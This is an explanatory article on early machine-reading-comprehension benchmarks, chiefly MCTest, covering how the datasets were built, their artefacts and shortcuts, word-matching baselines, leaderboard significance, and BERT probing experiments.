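# Machine-reading benchmarks before SQuAD: MCTest, CNN/Daily Mail, the Children's Book Test and their artefacts

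## What was a machine-reading test before SQuAD?

A test of machine reading comprehension gives a computer program a passage and a question about it, and the program earns a point if its answer matches the known one. Between 2013 and early 2016, researchers mainly used three datasets to track progress on this task. MCTest has short children's stories with multiple-choice questions. CNN/Daily Mail pairs news articles with one-sentence summary points, each with a name missing. The Children's Book Test takes twenty sentences from a children's book and blanks out a word in the twenty-first. SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, followed in June 2016 and changed the form of the task.

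A program can answer many of the questions in MCTest, CNN/Daily Mail and the Children's Book Test without doing much that a person would call reading.

### The task and its two formats

Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, treat the task as estimating a conditional probability, $p(a \mid c, q)$: how probable answer $a$ is, given the passage $c$ (for "context") and the question $q$. Where a test supplies a set $A$ of candidate answers, the system returns the most probable one,

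$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; p(a \mid c, q),$$

and its accuracy is the share of questions on which $\hat{a}$ is the known answer. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension*, give an equivalent definition and attach a condition to it: most native speakers should agree that the question is about the text and that the answer is correct. That condition is easy to overlook, and a program that generates questions by the hundred thousand has no way of checking it.

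The formula describes a reading test because it includes the passage, $c$. If a system scores just as well without the passage, it has only estimated $p(a \mid q)$, and its score reflects general knowledge or clues in the question's wording.

Questions came in two formats, and one invented passage will do for both:

> Mara left her umbrella on the bus. Okoye, the driver, found it at the depot and rang her that evening. His colleague Lena offered to drop it off.

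In the multiple-choice format, somebody writes a question and a few options:

> Where did Okoye find the umbrella? (A) at a café (B) at the depot (C) at Mara's house (D) in a shop

A cloze question is a statement with a hole in it. A placeholder, here X, marks the spot where a word or name stood, and the reader has to restore it:

> X telephoned Mara about a lost umbrella. (Candidates: Mara, Okoye, Lena)

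The formats overlap. The Children's Book Test removes a word and offers ten options, so Zeng and colleagues count it as both cloze and multiple-choice. Good multiple-choice questions take more work to make, because a person has to think up plausible wrong answers, whereas a program can make a cloze question from any sentence that bears on the passage.

The cloze item above also has a weakness. Mara's name already appears in the sentence, so she is probably not the answer, and a blind guess between the other two is right half the time. The guesser doesn't have to work out that "rang" and "telephoned" describe the same call. This is a shortcut, a way of answering correctly without using the ability being tested.

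### Cloze before computers

Wilson Taylor introduced the cloze procedure in 1953. Brown (2002), in *Do Cloze Tests Work?*, traces it to Taylor's work on how readable various written materials were for American schoolchildren. The experimenter deletes words from a passage mechanically, gives the passage to readers, and counts how many words they restore. If people fill the blanks easily, the passage is readable. The name comes from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for the tendency to complete a familiar but broken pattern, such as a circle with a gap.

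Taylor cared that nobody chose which words to blank out. In notes on Taylor's *"Cloze Procedure"* (1953), Matuschak quotes Taylor's contrast with the ordinary sentence-completion exam, where an examiner picks each blank in advance to test a particular piece of knowledge.

By 1956, when Taylor published *Recent Developments in the Use of “Cloze Procedure”*, researchers were also using the method to measure differences between people in comprehension, intelligence and knowledge. These tests kept the text fixed and graded the reader instead of the text. Machine-reading researchers kept that arrangement but replaced the reader with a program.

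CNN/Daily Mail blanks out only names, and the Children's Book Test blanks out words from four chosen classes. Both are therefore "rational" cloze tests, in which the test developer controls the types of word to delete. Chapelle and Abraham (1990), writing about language tests for students, distinguish these from fixed-ratio cloze tests, which delete, for instance, every seventh word. The choice matters because local grammar is enough to fill some blanks, while others depend on links across the whole text. In this respect, both benchmarks are closer to the exam Taylor was distinguishing his method from than to cloze as he first described it.

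### Children's stories, worksheets and news

Work on machines that answer questions about stories began with a harder problem than either format poses. Charniak (1972), in *Toward A Model Of Children's Story Comprehension*, describes Janet, who wants Jack's paints. She looks at the picture he is painting and tells him that the paints make it look funny. A child asked why she said this can see that she hopes Jack will give up the paints, but no sentence in the story states it. Charniak proposed a model that relates the story to knowledge of the world, and that generates important questions and tries to answer them as it goes along. The model was a theory of how to answer questions, and it did not give other researchers a common set of questions on which to compare their systems.

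In 1999, Hirschman, Light and colleagues built the reading test in *Deep Read* from remedial worksheets they bought from the publisher Remedia. The worksheets were for American pupils in grades 3 to 6. Each had a simulated news story and five questions, one each beginning with who, what, when, where and why. Sixty stories were used for development and about as many for the test, which had 300 questions. The worksheets were attractive because they were ready-made, came with an answer key, and would let researchers compare a program's score with a child's.

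The Deep Read system answered a question by returning the sentence of the story that shared the most words with it, regardless of their order. One story is about the Library of Congress, and one of its questions is "Who gave books to the new library?" The correct sentence, which says that Thomas Jefferson helped get it started by giving it 6,457 of his books, scores only 1 by plain word counting, for "books". Another sentence, "The next year, they began to rebuild the library", doesn't answer the question but scores 3, for "the", "to" and "library".

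Hirschman and colleagues therefore added some light linguistic processing. Reducing words to their stems makes "gave" and "giving" count as a match, which raises the Jefferson sentence's score to 2. A name tagger marks "Thomas Jefferson" as a person, and the score rises to 3 because a who-question carries the same mark. A filter then demotes any sentence that contains no person. Another module replaces pronouns such as "he" with the nearest preceding name.

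Hirschman and colleagues wrote in summary that their system found the correct sentence almost 40% of the time, against 4 to 5% for a random pick from a story of about twenty sentences. Their detailed figures are a little lower. Judged against sentences that a human annotator had marked as acceptable, plain word counting got 28% and the best fully automatic version got 33%. The best version overall, which used names and references that people had tagged by hand, got 36%. Why-questions were the hardest, at around 20%.

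A baseline is a simple method whose score shows how much of a test can be solved with little effort, and Deep Read provided one for the Remedia tests. Comparing a system with a baseline is more informative than comparing it with chance. If a later system scored 38% on these questions, its score would be far above chance but would be almost no evidence of understanding.

For 11% of the Remedia questions, the annotator could find no single sentence that properly answered the question, so a system that could only return sentences had a ceiling of 89%. This ceiling is one kind of artefact, a regularity that comes from how a dataset was made and that either gives answers away or makes them impossible for a system to return.

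CBC4Kids, the next collection, may contain the opposite kind. Researchers at MITRE, the organisation behind Deep Read, took 75 news stories from the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation's website for young people and wrote about 650 questions for them. Dalmas, Leidner and colleagues (2003), in *Generating Annotated Corpora for Reading Comprehension and Question Answering Evaluation*, ran a Deep Read-style word-overlap method on 481 of the questions and found an acceptable sentence 63% of the time. That is roughly double its success on the Remedia stories, which were for a much younger audience. One explanation they offer is that the question writers had a computer system in mind and, as instructed, avoided pronouns and similar back-references, which were frequent in the Remedia questions. If so, part of the 63% is an artefact of the writing instructions. The other explanation is that stories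 for small children use short sentences, which scatter the relevant words so that no one sentence matches well.

CBC4Kids also rated its questions by difficulty, and the scores at each level show fairly directly what word overlap can do. The method scored 74% on easy questions, which reuse the wording of the text or have their answer close by, 57% on moderate ones, and 43% on difficult ones, which use very different words or surround the right answer with tempting wrong ones. Dalmas and colleagues also point to a more basic defect, which is that counting shared words cannot distinguish "man bites dog" from "dog bites man".

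QA4MRE (Question Answering for Machine Reading Evaluation) was a shared task that also judged machine reading by question answering, and it was even smaller. Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) describe the 660 stories in *MCTest* as many times larger.

### Too small to learn from

Hermann and colleagues wrote that the existing collections held hundreds of examples and were mostly useful only for testing. A program like Deep Read can work with so few because people write its rules. A neural network has to learn from examples that "rang" and "telephoned" can report the same event, and that "he" in one sentence may be Okoye in the one before, and it has to do this for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words. Most of those words never appear in 300 questions. MCTest did not solve this, since its larger part has only 300 training stories with 1,200 questions. Hill, Bordes and colleagues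 (2015), in *The Goldilocks Principle*, considered it very difficult to train a statistical model on that alone.

Small test sets also give imprecise scores. At an accuracy of 33% on 300 questions, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two systems may be due to chance. Most of the individual improvements to Deep Read were too small to be statistically significant.

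Cloze questions made larger datasets possible because nobody has to write them. CNN and the Daily Mail already printed summary points beside their articles, and Hermann and colleagues used a program to remove a name from each point. Hill and colleagues did something similar with out-of-copyright books. The number of questions grew from a few thousand to more than a million.

| Dataset | Year | Source of the text | Question format | Questions | Candidates | Chance accuracy | Reported human accuracy |
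|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest | 2013 | Stories by paid online workers | Multiple choice | 2,640 | 4 | 25% | 97.7% (MC160, 160 stories); 96.9% (MC500, 500 stories) |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 2015 | News articles and their summary points | Cloze, names only | 387,420 (CNN); 997,467 (Daily Mail) | All names in the article, about 25 on average | About 4% | None reported |
| Children's Book Test | 2015 | Children's books from Project Gutenberg | Cloze with options | 687,343 | 10 | 10% | 81.6% (names); 81.6% (common nouns); 82.8% (verbs); 70.8% (prepositions) |

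The human scores need careful interpretation. For MCTest, Richardson and colleagues excluded raters who got fewer than 80% of the questions right and repaired faulty items, so their figures describe attentive people on cleaned-up questions. The Children's Book Test figures come from 15 native English speakers who attempted a tenth of the test questions. CNN/Daily Mail has a more serious gap because it had no human score, so nobody could tell whether a system at 70% was close to the highest achievable score or far below it.

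Chance accuracy is misleading in a different way, because it makes CNN/Daily Mail look by far the hardest of the three. A baseline that always picks the most frequent name in the article answers 33.2% of the CNN test questions correctly, about eight times the rate of random guessing.

### What SQuAD changed

SQuAD went back to questions written by people, but at a scale that could train a neural network. According to Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Reading Comprehension*, crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia articles, producing 107,785 question-answer pairs from 536 articles. Each answer is a span, meaning any unbroken stretch of words in the passage, rather than a choice from a list of candidates. A passage of 100 words contains 5,050 spans. About a third of the answers are names of people, places or other entities; the rest include dates, numbers, common noun phrases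 and whole clauses. Because the answer has to appear in the passage word for word, SQuAD can't include a question such as MCTest's "How many candies did Susan eat?", where the reader has to add up a total that the story never states.

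## How was MCTest built to defeat word matching?

Deep Read had found about a third of its answers by counting shared words. Richardson and colleagues at Microsoft Research wanted MCTest to have questions on which that method would fail. They also wanted to score comprehension as a whole. Researchers usually scored parts of language understanding, such as extracting facts from text, separately, and it was hard to tell from those scores how much closer a system had come to understanding a story.

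### Made-up stories in small words

MCTest uses fictional stories so that the answers can be found only in the story. A program can answer "Where is the Taj Mahal?" from Wikipedia or by searching the web, where thousands of pages repeat the fact. To find out where an invented turtle went after he left the grocery store, it has to use the story.

Writers were limited to about 8,000 words that a seven-year-old probably knows, taken from published ratings of the age at which people learn each word. The web form turned any other word red as the writer typed, and the story could not be submitted until the word was gone. Capitalised words were exempt, so writers could use any name. The list kept out politics, technology and other subjects that call for expertise, but otherwise left the choice of subject open.

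Each question has four options because multiple-choice answers can be scored without a human judge. Essays need a judge, and so does the older task of picking the sentence that best answers a question, since several sentences may be reasonable answers. The drawback is that the right answer is always among the options the system sees. *NewsQA (2016)*, which introduced a later set of questions about news articles, describes the short list of candidates as a "crutch" on which all the successful MCTest models relied.

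Richardson and colleagues recruited the writers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They considered hiring teachers or buying existing school tests, but crowd workers could produce more stories in more varied styles, and the results would be free of copyright.

### What the writers had to do

Writers had to live in the United States and received $2.50 for each story of 150 to 300 words with four questions about it. The median writer took 22 minutes, which works out to $6.82 an hour. The stories had to suit a child in grade school but could be about anything, and their subjects range from gardening to spaceships.

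Two of the instructions were meant to defeat word matching. The first required the wrong options to be reasonable and to include words from the story. Otherwise, if a question asked for a dog's name and only one of the four names appeared in the story, a program could find the answer by searching for each name.

The second instruction was that at least two of the four questions should need several sentences of the story to answer. A program like Deep Read would then find no single sentence containing the answer to those questions. Richardson and colleagues conceded that a sophisticated analysis of the words alone might still solve the whole test, but thought this much less likely. They were somewhat encouraged that standardised reading tests for people generally avoid questions answerable from one sentence.

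The sample story in the MCTest paper is about James the Turtle, who is always in trouble. He goes into town, pulls all the pudding off the grocery store shelves and eats two jars of it. At a fast food restaurant he orders 15 bags of fries, and he goes home without paying. His aunt Jane is waiting in his room to tell him she loves him but he must behave. About a month later, after much more trouble, he decides to be a better turtle.

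One question is what James pulled off the shelves in the store. The options are pudding, fries, food and splinters, and all four appear in the story (he got a splinter while sledding on the deck), so a program can't identify the answer by searching for each option alone. But one sentence mentions the store, the shelves, the pulling and the pudding, so a program can easily find the answer by matching the question against whole sentences.

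Another question asks what James did after ordering the fries. The right answer, that he went home without paying, is in the sentence after the one about the order. That sentence doesn't mention fries, so the reader has to connect the two. Two of the wrong options are also things James did, but he went to the grocery store earlier and resolved to be a better turtle later. The resolution also came after the fries, but a person sees at once that the question is about what James did next, even though its wording doesn't specify that.

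### From MC160 to MC500

Richardson and colleagues collected the stories in two batches, first MC160 and then MC500. For MC160, they gave each writer a sample story and a target school grade from 1 to 4, hoping that difficulty would rise with grade, but it varied little. They then read every story and its questions and corrected the errors by hand. Two thirds of the stories needed at least one correction, mostly of grammar. They also released the uncorrected versions for research on reading text with errors.

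Hand-editing a much larger set would have been too expensive, so crowd workers did most of the quality control for MC500. Prospective writers first had to judge whether each of 20 sentences was grammatical, and needed at least 80% correct to pass. Half the sentences contained an error, such as "You're car is very old". A pass mark of 90% would have stretched the collection from days to many weeks.

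To see whether the test was useful, the team collected 30 stories from writers who had passed it and 30 without it, then drew ten at random from each group and graded them blind on a scale of 1 to 5. The stories from tested writers averaged 4.3 and the others 3.2. As a side effect, the test reduced the share of stories about animals from 73% to 30%.

The team dropped the sample story because they feared it would steer the writers' choice of questions. To encourage variety, they offered each writer 15 random nouns from the vocabulary list. Using the nouns was optional, and writers included 3.9 on average. In the copy of MC500 on Hugging Face, one writer used 12 of the 15 in a story about a booger that sails off on a balloon and lands on an alligator.

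| | MC160 | MC500 |
|---|---|---|
| Stories for training, development and test | 70, 30, 60 | 300, 50, 150 |
| Average story length | 204 words | 212 words |
| Median writing time | 26 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Help for writers | Sample story and target grade | 15 optional nouns |
| Screening of writers | No grammar test | Grammar test, 80% to pass |
| Automatic check on the options | No | Yes |
| Editing | Every story, by hand | Items that raters' responses singled out |
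| Rater accuracy before and after editing | 95.3%, 97.7% | 95.3%, 96.9% |

### The rule about answers that appear in the story

The team had also learned from editing MC160 that asking for reasonable wrong options was not enough. One MC160 story on Hugging Face is about two orphans, Hawthorne and Kate. The options for a question about the girl's name are Patty, Katerina, Kate and Katherine, but only Kate appears in the story. For a question about what is wrong with her, the story mentions a heart problem but not the other options, which are flu, diabetes and a cold. A third question, about where the two live, also has only its correct option in the story. A program could get three of the story's four questions right by searching the text for each option.

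For MC500 the web form therefore enforced a rule. All four options had to be different, and each question had to meet one of two conditions:

- the correct answer does not appear in the story; or
- the correct answer appears, and so do at least two of the three wrong ones.

The first condition allows questions like "How many people got pies?", from an MC500 story about a woman who delivers pies by balloon. The answer, six, does not appear in the text, so the reader has to count the neighbours.

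The rule limits how well a program can do by searching the story for the answer options and guessing at random among those it finds. Under the first condition, the correct answer doesn't appear in the story, so the program is always wrong unless it finds none of the options, in which case it guesses among all four and is right one time in four. Under the second, it finds at least three options, so it is right at most one time in three.

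The software ignored word endings and very common words such as "the", and counted an answer as appearing in the story if at least half of its remaining words, rounded down, were there, so an answer with three such words needed only one match. Taken literally, this rule would count any one-word answer as present, because half of one rounds down to zero, so the software presumably required at least one match. The matching words didn't have to be together or mean the same thing as in the answer.

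A wrong option could therefore satisfy the rule without being plausible. In an MC500 story available on Hugging Face, a girl named Elena wakes up in the morning and greets the tree in the yard. One question asks at what time of day the story takes place. The correct answer, "Morning", appears in the text, so two wrong options must also use words from it. "At the end of the day" qualifies because Elena woke up "much like she did every day", and "Before the tree" qualifies because the story mentions a tree. Neither is a strong alternative to "Morning", and someone who hadn't read the story could rule out "Before the tree" because it isn't a time of day.

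The first condition also leaves a gap. Another MC500 story on Hugging Face has a question about which item a family did not take to the beach: a towel, a beach ball, a shovel or a bicycle. The story mentions all of them except the shovel, which is the answer. The form allowed the question because the correct answer was not in the story, but searching the story for each option and choosing the missing one still gives the right answer.

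Writers could also override the check by adding a special term to an answer if they thought the software had misjudged it. The rule tested each option on its own, so it did not guard against programs that search for words from the question and the option close together, as they are in the sentence about the pudding. Such word-matching baselines still answered more than half of the MC500 questions correctly.

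Word matching was hard to defeat partly because the person who wrote the questions had just written the story, and naturally reused its words. A pilot for *MCScript (2018)*, a later dataset of questions that call for common sense, had the same problem. People wrote questions with a text in front of them, and too many of the questions and answers were close to its wording, so the final collection used a different method.

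Richardson and colleagues suggested a stronger filter for future versions. Existing systems would be run while a writer was still at work, to check whether a machine could answer a new question too easily. The test would then get harder as the systems improved.

### Who decided that a question needed several sentences?

The writer of each MCTest story decided whether a question needed one sentence or several to answer. The form required each writer to mark at least two of the four questions as needing several sentences, but it could not check whether they did. In the notes that accompany the data, Richardson and colleagues explain that the labels "one" and "multiple" record what the writer marked.

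Some of the "multiple" labels are clearly right. In a story about a bicycle race, Todd is on a blue bicycle in one sentence, and a much later sentence makes it clear that he would win, so a reader needs both to say what colour of bicycle won. Other questions have the label only because of a pronoun. For "Who threw rocks at Maxine and Thomas?", the sentence about the rocks begins with "She", and the reader has to trace "She" to Cindy in the sentence before. This is an example of coreference, where different expressions refer to the same thing.

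Some of the "multiple" labels are hard to defend. "What color is Steve's boat?" has one, although a single sentence describes Steve riding in "his red boat". A system that scores nearly as well on the "multiple" questions as on the others may therefore be combining sentences, or it may be answering questions that never required it to.

### Ten raters and 29 questions

Once a writer had finished an MC500 story, ten new workers read it, answered its questions, and rated it for grammar, clarity and suitability for a child. They could also mark a question as unclear. Each rater earned 15 cents a story, so ten raters added $1.50 to the writer's $2.50, for a total of $4.00 a story. At that rate, all of MC500 cost about $2,000, or a dollar a question.

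Richardson and colleagues removed the 4.1% of raters who scored below 80% on the questions they had not marked as unclear, and with them 4.2% of the judgements. Most of those removed had judged a single story. One had answered 1,056 questions with 29% accuracy, little better than chance, and was apparently clicking at random for the money.

The team used the remaining ratings to decide what to inspect by hand. They inspected the forty stories with the poorest marks and threw out two. They also inspected the 29 questions, fewer than 2% of the total, that at least five raters had got wrong or called unclear. They changed the question in 5 cases, the answers in 8, both in 2 and the story in 6, and left the other 8 alone. All of this took one person one day. Richardson and colleagues estimated that the result matched the quality of the hand-edited set, MC160, at a tenth of the editing cost. MC160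 remained measurably better only in grammar.

This procedure catches questions that people can't answer, but it can miss faulty questions that they can. One MC500 question asks how many chickens were on the purple fence, but the only fence in the story is blue. Presumably most raters still chose five, the number of chickens on the blue fence, so the mistake survived.

Removing the weakest raters slightly inflated the final accuracy figures of 97.7% and 96.9%. Even if every discarded MC500 judgement had been wrong, accuracy would still have been about 93%. The figures are therefore good evidence that an attentive reader can answer nearly all of MCTest's questions.

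The team kept the test answers in a separate archive and asked researchers to download them only when ready for a final evaluation. They expected people to tune their systems to the 210 test stories over time anyway, and planned to issue new test sets from time to time. The plan is still on Microsoft's download page for MCTest, but the page has only the original stories.

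## How much of MCTest could be solved without understanding the story?

To test their precautions, Richardson and colleagues wrote two word-matching programs and combined them. Neither program parses sentences, resolves pronouns or stores word meanings. The combination correctly answered about 60% of the MC500 test questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Other researchers took until 2016 to reach 71%.

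### The sliding window

The first program scores each answer option separately. It puts the words of the question and the option into one set, ignoring order and repeats. Then it slides a window with as many words as the set along the story, one word at a time, and at each position adds up the weights of the words in the window that belong to the set. The option's score is the highest total.

A matched word $w$ has the weight

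$$\mathrm{IC}(w) = \log\left(1 + \frac{1}{C(w)}\right),$$

where $C(w)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the story. With natural logarithms, a word that occurs once is worth 0.693, a word that occurs twice 0.405, and a word that occurs three times 0.288. Matching "the" therefore earns less than matching a name that comes up once.

If $Q$ is the set of question words, $A_i$ the words of option $i$, $S_i = Q \cup A_i$, and $P_k$ the $k$-th word of the story, the score is

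$$sw_i = \max_j \sum_{k=j}^{j+|S_i|-1} \begin{cases}\mathrm{IC}(P_k) & \text{if } P_k \in S_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

### The distance score

The window misses any connection between words that are further apart than its own length, so the second program measures distances. It first discards stop words, meaning very common words such as "the" and "did", and ignores any word of the option that is also in the question. For each remaining question word $q$ that occurs in the story, it finds the closest remaining word $a$ of the option, counting neighbouring words as a distance of 1. It averages these distances and divides by the longest distance possible in a story of $|P|$ words:

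$$d_i = \frac{1}{|P|-1} \cdot \operatorname*{average}_{q} \; \min_{a} \; \mathrm{dist}(q, a).$$

If the story contains none of the question's remaining words, or none of the option's, then $d_i = 1$, the worst value. The combined program chooses the option with the highest $sw_i - \lambda d_i$, where $\lambda$ is the weight given to distance.

This is the corrected version. The 2013 paper mistakenly gave the smallest distance for any question word instead of the average, and it set $\lambda$ to 1. Richardson and colleagues published the correction on *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)*, the dataset's results page, along with new values of $\lambda$ tuned on the development stories, 11 for MC500 and 10 for MC160.

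They also changed how they scored ties. The original program broke ties at random, and the resulting noise had hidden the benefit of tuning $\lambda$. Under the new rule, if three options tie for first place and one of them is right, the program gets a third of a point.

### One hit and one miss

This invented passage has 22 words:

> Mia put the map in her bag. By the lake she gave the map to Leo. He put it in his boot.

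Suppose that two questions share the options bag, lake, boot and tent. Three of the four appear in the passage, so both questions would pass the MC500 rule about answers that appear in the story. With $\lambda = 11$, the scores are:

| Question | Option | Window score | Average distance (words) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did Mia put the map? | **bag** (correct) | 2.48 | 4.67 | **0.04** |
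| | lake | 1.79 | 7 | −1.87 |
| | boot | 1.79 | 11 | −3.97 |
| | tent | 1.79 | not in passage | −9.21 |
| Where is the map now? | bag | 1.39 | 3 | **−0.19** |
| | lake | 1.67 | 4 | −0.42 |
| | **boot** (correct) | 0.98 | 8 | −3.21 |
| | tent | 0.98 | not in passage | −10.02 |

For the first question and the option "bag", the set has seven words: where, did, Mia, put, the, map and bag. The first seven words of the passage include five of them, with weights that add up to 2.48. "Bag" is 6 words from "Mia", 5 from the nearest "put" and 3 from the nearest "map", an average of 4.67. Dividing this average by 21 and multiplying by 11 gives a penalty of 2.44. Subtracting the penalty from 2.48 leaves 0.04, the best score of the four options.

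The uncorrected distance rule would have scored "boot" too favourably here, because it would have counted only the distance of 4 words to the "put" in the last sentence and not the distance of 21 words to "Mia".

The program gets the second question wrong. The last sentence refers to the map as "it", so the nearest "map" is 8 words from "boot" but only 3 from "bag". Even if somebody replaced "it" with "the map", the program would have no way to identify the last place mentioned as the map's current location, because neither formula uses the order of events.

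### Roughly half the questions

On the MC500 test questions, the window alone scored 54.28% and the combined program 59.93%. On MC160, they scored 58.26% and 68.02%. Before the correction, Richardson and colleagues had reported 56.67% on MC500 and 66.25% on MC160 for the combined program.

Some of these correct answers are luck. If the program solved a share $k$ of the questions and guessed blindly on the others, its accuracy would be $k + (1-k)/4$, which gives a $k$ of about 47% for MC500 and 57% for MC160. The estimate is crude because word matching can also steer the program towards a wrong option, as it did with the map. The program then does worse than guessing on the questions it can't solve, so the share it does solve must be higher than this estimate.

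Richardson and colleagues had hoped that questions needing several sentences would be too hard for this kind of program. In the original paper, it scored 57.35% on the 272 MC500 test questions that their writers had marked as needing one sentence and 56.10% on the 328 marked as needing several. With so few questions, the 1.25-point gap is well within chance. Over all 2,000 MC500 questions, the gap was about five points, 60.44% against 55.53%.

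Questions labelled "multiple" were little harder for a word-matching program. One reason is that some labels are wrong, as with the colour of Steve's boat. Another is that the window ignores full stops, so it can match words from two neighbouring sentences without connecting their meanings. The results on MC160 are inconsistent, with a gap of 18 points on its test questions but less than one point on its training and development questions.

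The label "multiple" still has some value, because some of the questions that carry it do seem to be harder for a program that analyses grammar. Richardson and colleagues also tried a textual entailment system, a program that estimates whether a text implies a given statement. They turned each question and option into a statement, such as "James pulled pudding off of the shelves in the grocery store", and chose the one the system rated most likely to be implied by the story. This system scored 55.01% on MC500, less than the word matcher, but the two combined scored 63.33%. The combination correctly answered 68.01% of the one-sentence questions and 59.45% of those marked "multiple".

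### Better word matching

In *A Strong Lexical Matching Method for the Machine Comprehension Test*, Smith, Greco and colleagues (2015) tested how much they could improve matching. Their program passes over the story repeatedly, widening its window one word at a time from 2 words to 30, and adds up the scores. It also counts matches across the whole story. On the training and development questions, these changes raised accuracy by about three points on MC160 but only half a point on MC500.

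They then added stemming, as Deep Read had done, and some rules. To handle coreference, the program replaces pronouns and other references with the name they stand for and scores the story again. This helped with who, which and where questions, but not why questions, so the program applies it only to certain kinds of question. For a question such as "What did James not eat for dinner?", the program reverses the word scores, so that an option with less support in the story scores higher.

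The result was 62.67% on the MC500 test questions, or 65.96% with the entailment system added. Smith and colleagues broke the second figure down by type of question:

| Type of question (MC500 test) | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 62 | 80.65% |
| What | 317 | 68.77% |
| Who | 77 | 58.44% |
| Order or time | 39 | 56.41% |
| Numbers | 43 | 48.26% |
| Negation | 29 | 34.48% |

The system did worst of all on negation, even though it had a rule for those questions. It got 10 of the 29 right, too few to show it did better than guessing. The rule reverses the scores, which works when the answer is missing from the story, like the shovel that the family left at home. It fails when the story mentions every option and the reader has to work out which one something didn't happen to.

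Questions about numbers often require counting characters or objects. One calls for the probability of an event and another for a calculation of volume.

Why-questions had been the hardest for Deep Read, at around 20%, but here they were the easiest of the common types. The answer options probably explain much of this. Smith and colleagues print a story about Pauly, a hairy sailor whom a zoo worker mistakes for a monkey. The right answer to why Pauly felt he didn't belong in the monkey cage is "Because he wasn't a monkey", and the story contains those same words in the sentence about the cage. A long answer copied from the story gives a word matcher many words to match. However, accuracy on why-questions fell without the entailment system, so word matching did not account for all of it.

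### The leaderboard to 2016

Three other teams published systems in 2015, a few months before Smith and colleagues. Narasimhan and Barzilay chose important sentences from the story and used the relations between them. Sachan and colleagues, who included Matthew Richardson of the MCTest team, combined the question and an answer option into a statement, then looked for the best alignment between that statement and pieces of the story, with links between mentions of the same person or event. Wang and colleagues started from the original word-matching scores and added information about grammar, the roles of people and things in events, coreference and word similarity. They trained a classifier to weight each of these.

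*A Parallel-Hierarchical Model for Machine Comprehension on Sparse Data* (Trischler, Ye and colleagues, 2016) beat the previous best result on MC500 with a neural network. The network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words with related meanings can match without being identical. It compares the question and option with the story by whole sentences, word by word, and through two sliding windows.

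| System | Year | MC160 test | MC500 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 2013 | 58.26% | 54.28% |
| Window and distance | 2013 | 68.02% | 59.93% |
| Window, distance and entailment | 2013 | 69.27% | 63.33% |
| Narasimhan and Barzilay | 2015 | 73.23% | 63.75% |
| Smith and colleagues, with entailment | 2015 | 74.27% | 65.96% |
| Sachan and colleagues | 2015 | Not reported | 67.83% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2015 | 75.27% | 69.94% |
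| Trischler and colleagues | 2016 | 74.58% | 71.00% |

Trischler and colleagues removed the parts of their network one at a time. Removing the comparison of individual words within sentences lowered accuracy on MC500 the most, from 71.00% to 64.33%. Removing the part that treated two or three neighbouring sentences as one lowered it to 66.51%, but removing the part that joined the best-matching sentences from anywhere in the story lowered it by less than a point. They concluded that the evidence for most of the "multiple" questions is in adjacent sentences, which helps to explain why the simple window had worked reasonably well on them.

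One of the two windows runs over the words of each sentence in an order based on its grammar. Trischler and colleagues give an example from MCTest, "Jenny, Mrs. Mustard's helper, called the police." If the question is who called the police, an ordinary window gives the answer "Mrs. Mustard", because that name is nearer to "called". Reordering the sentence puts "Jenny" next to the verb. Removing that window lowered the score by just one point, even though reordering looks like a real advance on matching.

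About a tenth of the remaining errors on the validation questions were on questions about quantity and another tenth on questions about order, and the network could not count or track time. Trischler and colleagues wrote that "the model imitates reasoning with a heuristic". They thought MCTest was too simple, and almost certainly too small, to teach a system to reason.

### What 600 questions can resolve

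The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an accuracy of 70% on the 600 test questions of MC500, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{600}} \approx 0.0187,$$

or 1.87 percentage points, which makes the 95% margin about 3.7 points either way. Trischler and colleagues led Wang and colleagues by 1.06 points, or about six questions. The scores do not show which system was better.

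MC160 has only 240 test questions, so an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The top four systems scored within about two points of each other, a difference of about five questions.

Comparing two systems question by question is more sensitive because both face the same stories. Smith and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. By that test, their improvement over the original word matcher, from 59.93% to 62.67% on MC500, was statistically significant. However, a lead of six questions would be significant only if the two systems split on about ten questions or fewer, and systems as different as these two probably split on many more.

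Nobody can run this test from the overall percentages, so Richardson and colleagues invited researchers to submit a file with their system's score for every option. The leaderboard has such files only for the original baselines. The broader trend is still clear, since the 11-point gap between the original word matcher and the 2016 network is 66 questions.

### BERT on scrambled stories

BERT is a language model trained first on a large body of ordinary text and then fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of a particular task. Si, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, fine-tuned the large version, which has 340 million parameters, and measured 74.7% on MC160 and 69.3% on MC500, about what Wang and colleagues had achieved in 2015.

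In their first set of experiments, Si and colleagues trained BERT normally and altered the test. In one alteration, they scrambled the words of the question and the wrong options, then added the resulting meaningless string to the end of the story. For the question about where the map is now, the string might be "tent the now lake map bag is where". A person would ignore it, but BERT's accuracy on MC500 fell to 31.6%, close to chance.

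Another alteration attached a random sentence from the story to each wrong option and left the right option unchanged. BERT then scored 19.1%, which is worse than guessing. A system that favours the option with the most words from the story would make the same mistake.

Si and colleagues concluded that BERT depends heavily on keywords and does not need correct word order, but one of their results limits the second claim. When they replaced all three wrong options with scrambled copies of the right answer, so that every option had the same words, BERT chose the unscrambled one 63.6% of the time on MC500. BERT was therefore sensitive to word order, at least in the options, even though a few stray keywords in the story could mislead it.

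The second set of experiments altered the training questions and left the test as it was:

| Training material | MC160 test | MC500 test |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| Words of the question scrambled | 70.8% | 62.9% |
| Words of the story scrambled | 60.2% | 50.8% |
| Question removed | 61.7% | 59.5% |
| Story removed | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Both removed | 31.8% | 38.3% |
| No training: always choose the longest option | 34.6% | 35.0% |

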